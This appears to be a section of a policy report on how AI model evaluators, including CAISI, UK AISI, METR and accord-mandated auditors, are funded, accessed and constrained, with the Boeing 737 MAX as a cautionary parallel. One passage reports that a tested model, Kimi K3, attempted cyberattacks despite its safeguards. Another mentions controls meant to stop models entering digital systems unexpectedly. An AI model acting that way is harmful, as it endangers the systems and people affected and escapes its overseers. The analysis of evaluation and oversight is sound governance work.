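CAISI is less likely to lose access to American models, but it has little control over its own work. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The director of NIST then became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in early November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

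Officials also reduced what the public could learn from CAISI. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out President Trump's executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

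The pause was not complete. In a letter of 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cites a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that CAISI and UK AISI made in July. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Senator Budd, a Republican, had asked the White House in his June *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the centre publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and American companies.

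CAISI's small budget makes it easier to sideline. Transformer puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million allocation and half of a two-year government loan, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. One bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but developers and other departments would still not have to act on its findings.

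According to Transformer, the government relied little on CAISI, its specialist testing office, when it restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government's directive took it offline, and Transformer reports that the results had little effect on the decision. People with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, had more influence.

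Closer ties to the White House might change that. On 12 October The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, would move there. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. An official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

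Supporters of the move expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the industry. Both could happen. Testers who report to the officials making a decision have a better chance of influencing it, but those officials also have political reasons to prefer certain results. Published reports would let outsiders check for interference, but the centre has stopped publishing them.

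### What private evaluators agree to

METR and other private evaluators don't report to ministers, but they work under contracts they negotiate with developers. Most of these contracts are confidential, and the terms that have become public cover three matters.

OpenAI said in its 2025 post on external testing that it offers evaluators money or free use of its models, and that no payment depends on the results. Some evaluators decline the money. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and computing credits. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but paid evaluators may still hope to be hired again, and even unpaid ones need access to the developer's next model.

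A reviewer may need trade secrets to interpret a test, and no developer will share them without a promise of confidentiality. That promise can also hide a disagreement or keep readers from judging a review's effect, as when METR removed its reference to OpenAI's draft paper on gpt-oss.

METR disclosed in its report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that no other report on its website had required such approval. OpenAI could limit its review to trade secrets, which would be easy to defend. But a communications department has other interests, and readers can't tell whether it asked for changes. METR's disclosure at least lets them take that into account.

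Readers can also credit a reviewer with work it never did. METR has warned people not to assume that it officially oversees all the leading companies and would speak up if it saw anything alarming. It described its early evaluations as confidential work without the access that a proper evaluation needs, and worried that its name could make companies look safer than they were. METR also rejected the excuse that no outsider is competent to do more. It admitted that its staff were stretched but thought developers' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

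A developer that dislikes one reviewer's terms can look for another. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September, as the news about Mythos 5.1 spread, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed OpenAI's security incidents. The institute was presumably METR, and its access may well lead to deeper scrutiny than a British test before launch. But Anthropic chose its reviewer and could choose a different one next year.

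### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Private reviewers will soon have more work. In September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models, signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". On 3 December members of his AI task force met them to set dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

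- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a process for internal controls, which should among other things stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether the company is complying with the accord.

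The company therefore chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. The auditor would naturally report to the board committee, but the announced terms don't say who else will receive the findings, whether anyone will publish them, or what happens if the auditor objects to a release. They also don't require the auditor to have any particular qualifications. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

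Oddly, the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. That could be an advantage if the companies let them help write the standards. Otherwise, an auditor will have to accept whatever its client decides in January.

| Reviewer | Who lets it in | Who pays | Who controls what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The developer; in September 2026 the White House also intervened | British government | The institute, as part of the British government |
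| CAISSI | The developer, under pressure from other parts of the government | US government | Officials who told it to stop in June 2026 |
| METR | The developer | Mostly donors | METR, within its confidentiality agreements; OpenAI also approved the report on GPT-5 |
| Auditors under the accord | The developer | The developer | Not stated |

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors apply published standards, have their work inspected by a public board, and can lose their licences. Transformer describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would bring AI auditing closer to this system. It would require frontier developers to have an auditor licensed by CAISI, though developers could still reject the auditor's recommendations. An auditor that could lose its licence has a reason to resist its client, and the accord's announced terms give reviewers no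 such reason.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that a legal power to refuse approval is not enough if the reviewer depends on the company for information. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began its review when Boeing applied for approval in 2012 and could have withheld approval at any time until it certified the aircraft in March 2017.

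Congress allows the FAA to delegate much of its checking to employees of the manufacturer, who know the aircraft best. At Boeing, these employees act on the FAA's behalf, but the company manages and pays them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House transportation committee, documents several cases in which they knew of a safety concern and the FAA did not hear of it. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

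Boeing changed MCAS during the review. The first version worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In a 2020 timeline of the certification, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved in checking it to assess it independently.

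Some of this was deliberate. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial. But the FAA also hesitated to use the power it had. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash.

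People who test frontier models face a problem similar to the one with MCAS. Developers keep training a model after reviewers have seen it, and one team may know of a change that another doesn't. A configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Nothing suggests deceit, but a reviewer who sees only what the company supplies can't easily tell a mistake from concealment.

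In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including later changes, and gives the agency a say over which of their employees may act on its behalf. Developers could make similar promises to AI reviewers without a law. They could report every important change made after a test and let someone outside the company approve the auditors hired under the accord.

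### What trust can bring

Supporters of voluntary testing can also cite the 737 MAX. The FAA had every power that Newton-Rex wants for an AI tester and still did not learn what it needed to. A law can compel a company to hand over specified documents, but officials have to know what to ask for. An engineer who trusts the testers may mention, without being asked, a half-finished safeguard or a result that nobody in the company understands yet.

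UK AISI's experience supports this. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Davies, one of its computer scientists, said the companies "actually strengthen their system with us." De Zoete attributes the institute's access to "trusted relationships", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Maintaining that trust does not appear to have made the institute reluctant to publish, since it released its findings on Mythos 5 and Astra within weeks of each other.

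American aviation combines trust with legal power. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which can't punish them, while the FAA keeps its authority over licences. Pilots would probably tell the FAA much less. An AI tester without enforcement powers could have a role like NASA's, provided a separate regulator had enforcement powers like the FAA's.

But a good relationship with a developer does not protect a reviewer's access from third parties. UK AISI worked closely with Anthropic on safeguards but did not get access to Mythos 5.1, possibly because of a request from another government. A British law could give UK AISI a claim to see any model on sale in Britain, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale there. Such a law might also lead a developer's lawyers to tell its engineers to provide only what the law requires.
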